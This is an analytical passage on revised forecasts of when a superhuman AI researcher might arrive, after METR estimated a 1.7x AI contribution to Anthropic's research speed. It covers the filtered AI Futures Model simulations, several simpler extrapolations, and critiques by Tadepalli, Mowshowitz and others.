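Within five days, Lifland and colleagues published new forecasts. They kept the model and its input ranges but discarded every simulation that didn't match METR's estimate. Each simulation draws its own input values, so those that remain tend to have values that give AI a large effect early. In the typical remaining simulation, AI had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher in these simulations is February 2027.

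The group then added a second condition, that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May, which gave later dates. A simulation that matches only the November figure may have reached it through a very sudden rise, which would continue just as steeply afterwards. The May condition excludes the steepest of these paths.

Lifland and colleagues also made several simpler forecasts, most of which leave out any further acceleration from automation:

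| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, filtered to match 1.7 in November | February 2027 |
| Continue the recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Continue the growth in how much uplift each ECI point adds | July or December 2027 |
| Continue Anthropic's figures on how much R&D it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model, if a software-only singularity happens | Some time in 2027 |
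| Continue the growth in uplift that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |

The taste extrapolation gives September if it includes uncertainty about the inputs and July if it doesn't. The two dates in the third row depend on whether AI's help a year earlier matched what staff reported or was close to zero.

A faster pace of progress brings forward the date when AI matches the best researchers' taste, even if the pace doesn't increase further. Suppose AI's taste matched a median researcher's in September 2026, three standard deviations below the best, and improves by three standard deviations per year at the 2025 pace. It would match the best researchers in September 2027 at that pace, or in March 2027 at twice that pace.

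After considering these results, every member of the group forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of that year.

### Why the model missed

Lifland and colleagues looked for the error in the model's inputs and structure, but they call the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions. One of their leading candidates concerns coding by AI systems close to the automated-coder milestone. Davidson also mentions stronger coding uplift as a possible cause of the surprise, along with better AI performance on the rest of research.

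If coding uplift is the cause, the remaining gains from faster coding may be limited, since experiments become the bottleneck. If AI's research taste is better than the group thought, full automation is closer. Some evidence supports this second explanation. In August, Halstead cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste, but only on tasks with checkable answers.

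The model's inputs may also have been out of date. Halstead noted in August that its projections of computing power and staff had not changed since December, although he now expected more spending on data centres. He also mentioned a rumour that unused gains in pretraining might make progress in 2026 unusually fast. Either would make the model's forecasts of progress too slow, for reasons unrelated to AI's help with research.

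### Refitting to one estimate

When a model gives an observation less than a 4% chance, either the model or the observation may be wrong. The filter treats the observation as correct. Suppose AI's true contribution is either about 1.7, with a prior chance of 4%, or much smaller. If METR would be five times as likely to report its figures if 1.7 is right, the chance that 1.7 is right rises from 4% to only 17%. If METR would be twenty times as likely, the chance rises to 45%. A forecaster who trusted the August model would therefore still seriously doubt METR's estimate.

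A forecaster who no longer trusts the model can reasonably give METR's estimate more weight. But that distrust also makes the filtered dates harder to defend, because they come from the same model. They depend on a small number of simulations at the edge of the input ranges, where the group had the least reason to think carefully about each value. If the model's forecast missed because its structure is wrong, filtering the inputs won't fix the structure.

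METR's estimate is also uncertain. METR puts the overall speed-up at a factor of 1.3 to 3 and guesses that AI caused 80% of it, so AI's contribution could be between about 1.2 and 2.6. Outsiders also have little way to verify the 80% figure, as 凤凰网 points out.

All of this comes from one company. That is a bigger problem for judging whether the loop works as the model describes than for predicting when the first superhuman AI researcher will appear, since that date depends mostly on the fastest company. The strongest point on this in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) is that Google DeepMind has recently caught up on public benchmarks, although most observers thought its internal models were weaker. If AI help were already decisive, the company with the best internal models should have pulled further ahead.

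Tadepalli also thinks the reports of very high labour uplift can't be right. The formula he uses implies that if AI made every researcher 7 times as fast, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experiment compute, than give up its AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was 40% of headcount or 30% of compute, which implies an uplift of only about 1.3. However, OpenAI asked what they would give up to use the newest models instead of GPT-5.2, so the survey leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already provided. Tadepalli expects the true uplift to be higher.

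The most basic disagreement is about what happens after AI research is automated. Tadepalli points out that METR's result provides no evidence about whether a superhuman AI researcher could quickly match top experts in other fields. Many people who expect slower progress think the main obstacle will come then, because AI will need data from fields where success is hard to measure.

*AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) presents a variant of the group's November model that divides research taste into two parts. The first is judging whether a result from a small experiment will hold at large scale, which researchers can check, and the second is judging whether a better score reflects something of real value, which is much harder to check. If both improve by three standard deviations for each year's worth of progress at the 2025 pace, AI surpasses top experts in June 2027. If the second improves by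 only half a standard deviation, the date moves to February 2029. Nobody has measured either rate well, so a single plausible guess can delay the predicted date by 20 months.

Other readers accepted the direction of the change but not its size. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if, without a deliberate slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He worried that some people now treated superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a possibility. He also questioned why the exact points on one graph had changed so many minds, when Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing rapid internal progress for months.

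Anthropic's rate of progress in May 2027 will test the filtered forecast. If the multiplier for AI's contribution rose from 1.2 in May to 1.7 in November, the part above 1 grew 3.5-fold in six months. Another six months of growth at that rate would bring the multiplier to about 3.5 by May 2027. If Anthropic's progress is still only about twice as fast as the old rate by then, the filtered simulations will have overestimated the acceleration, even if METR's estimate for November was correct.
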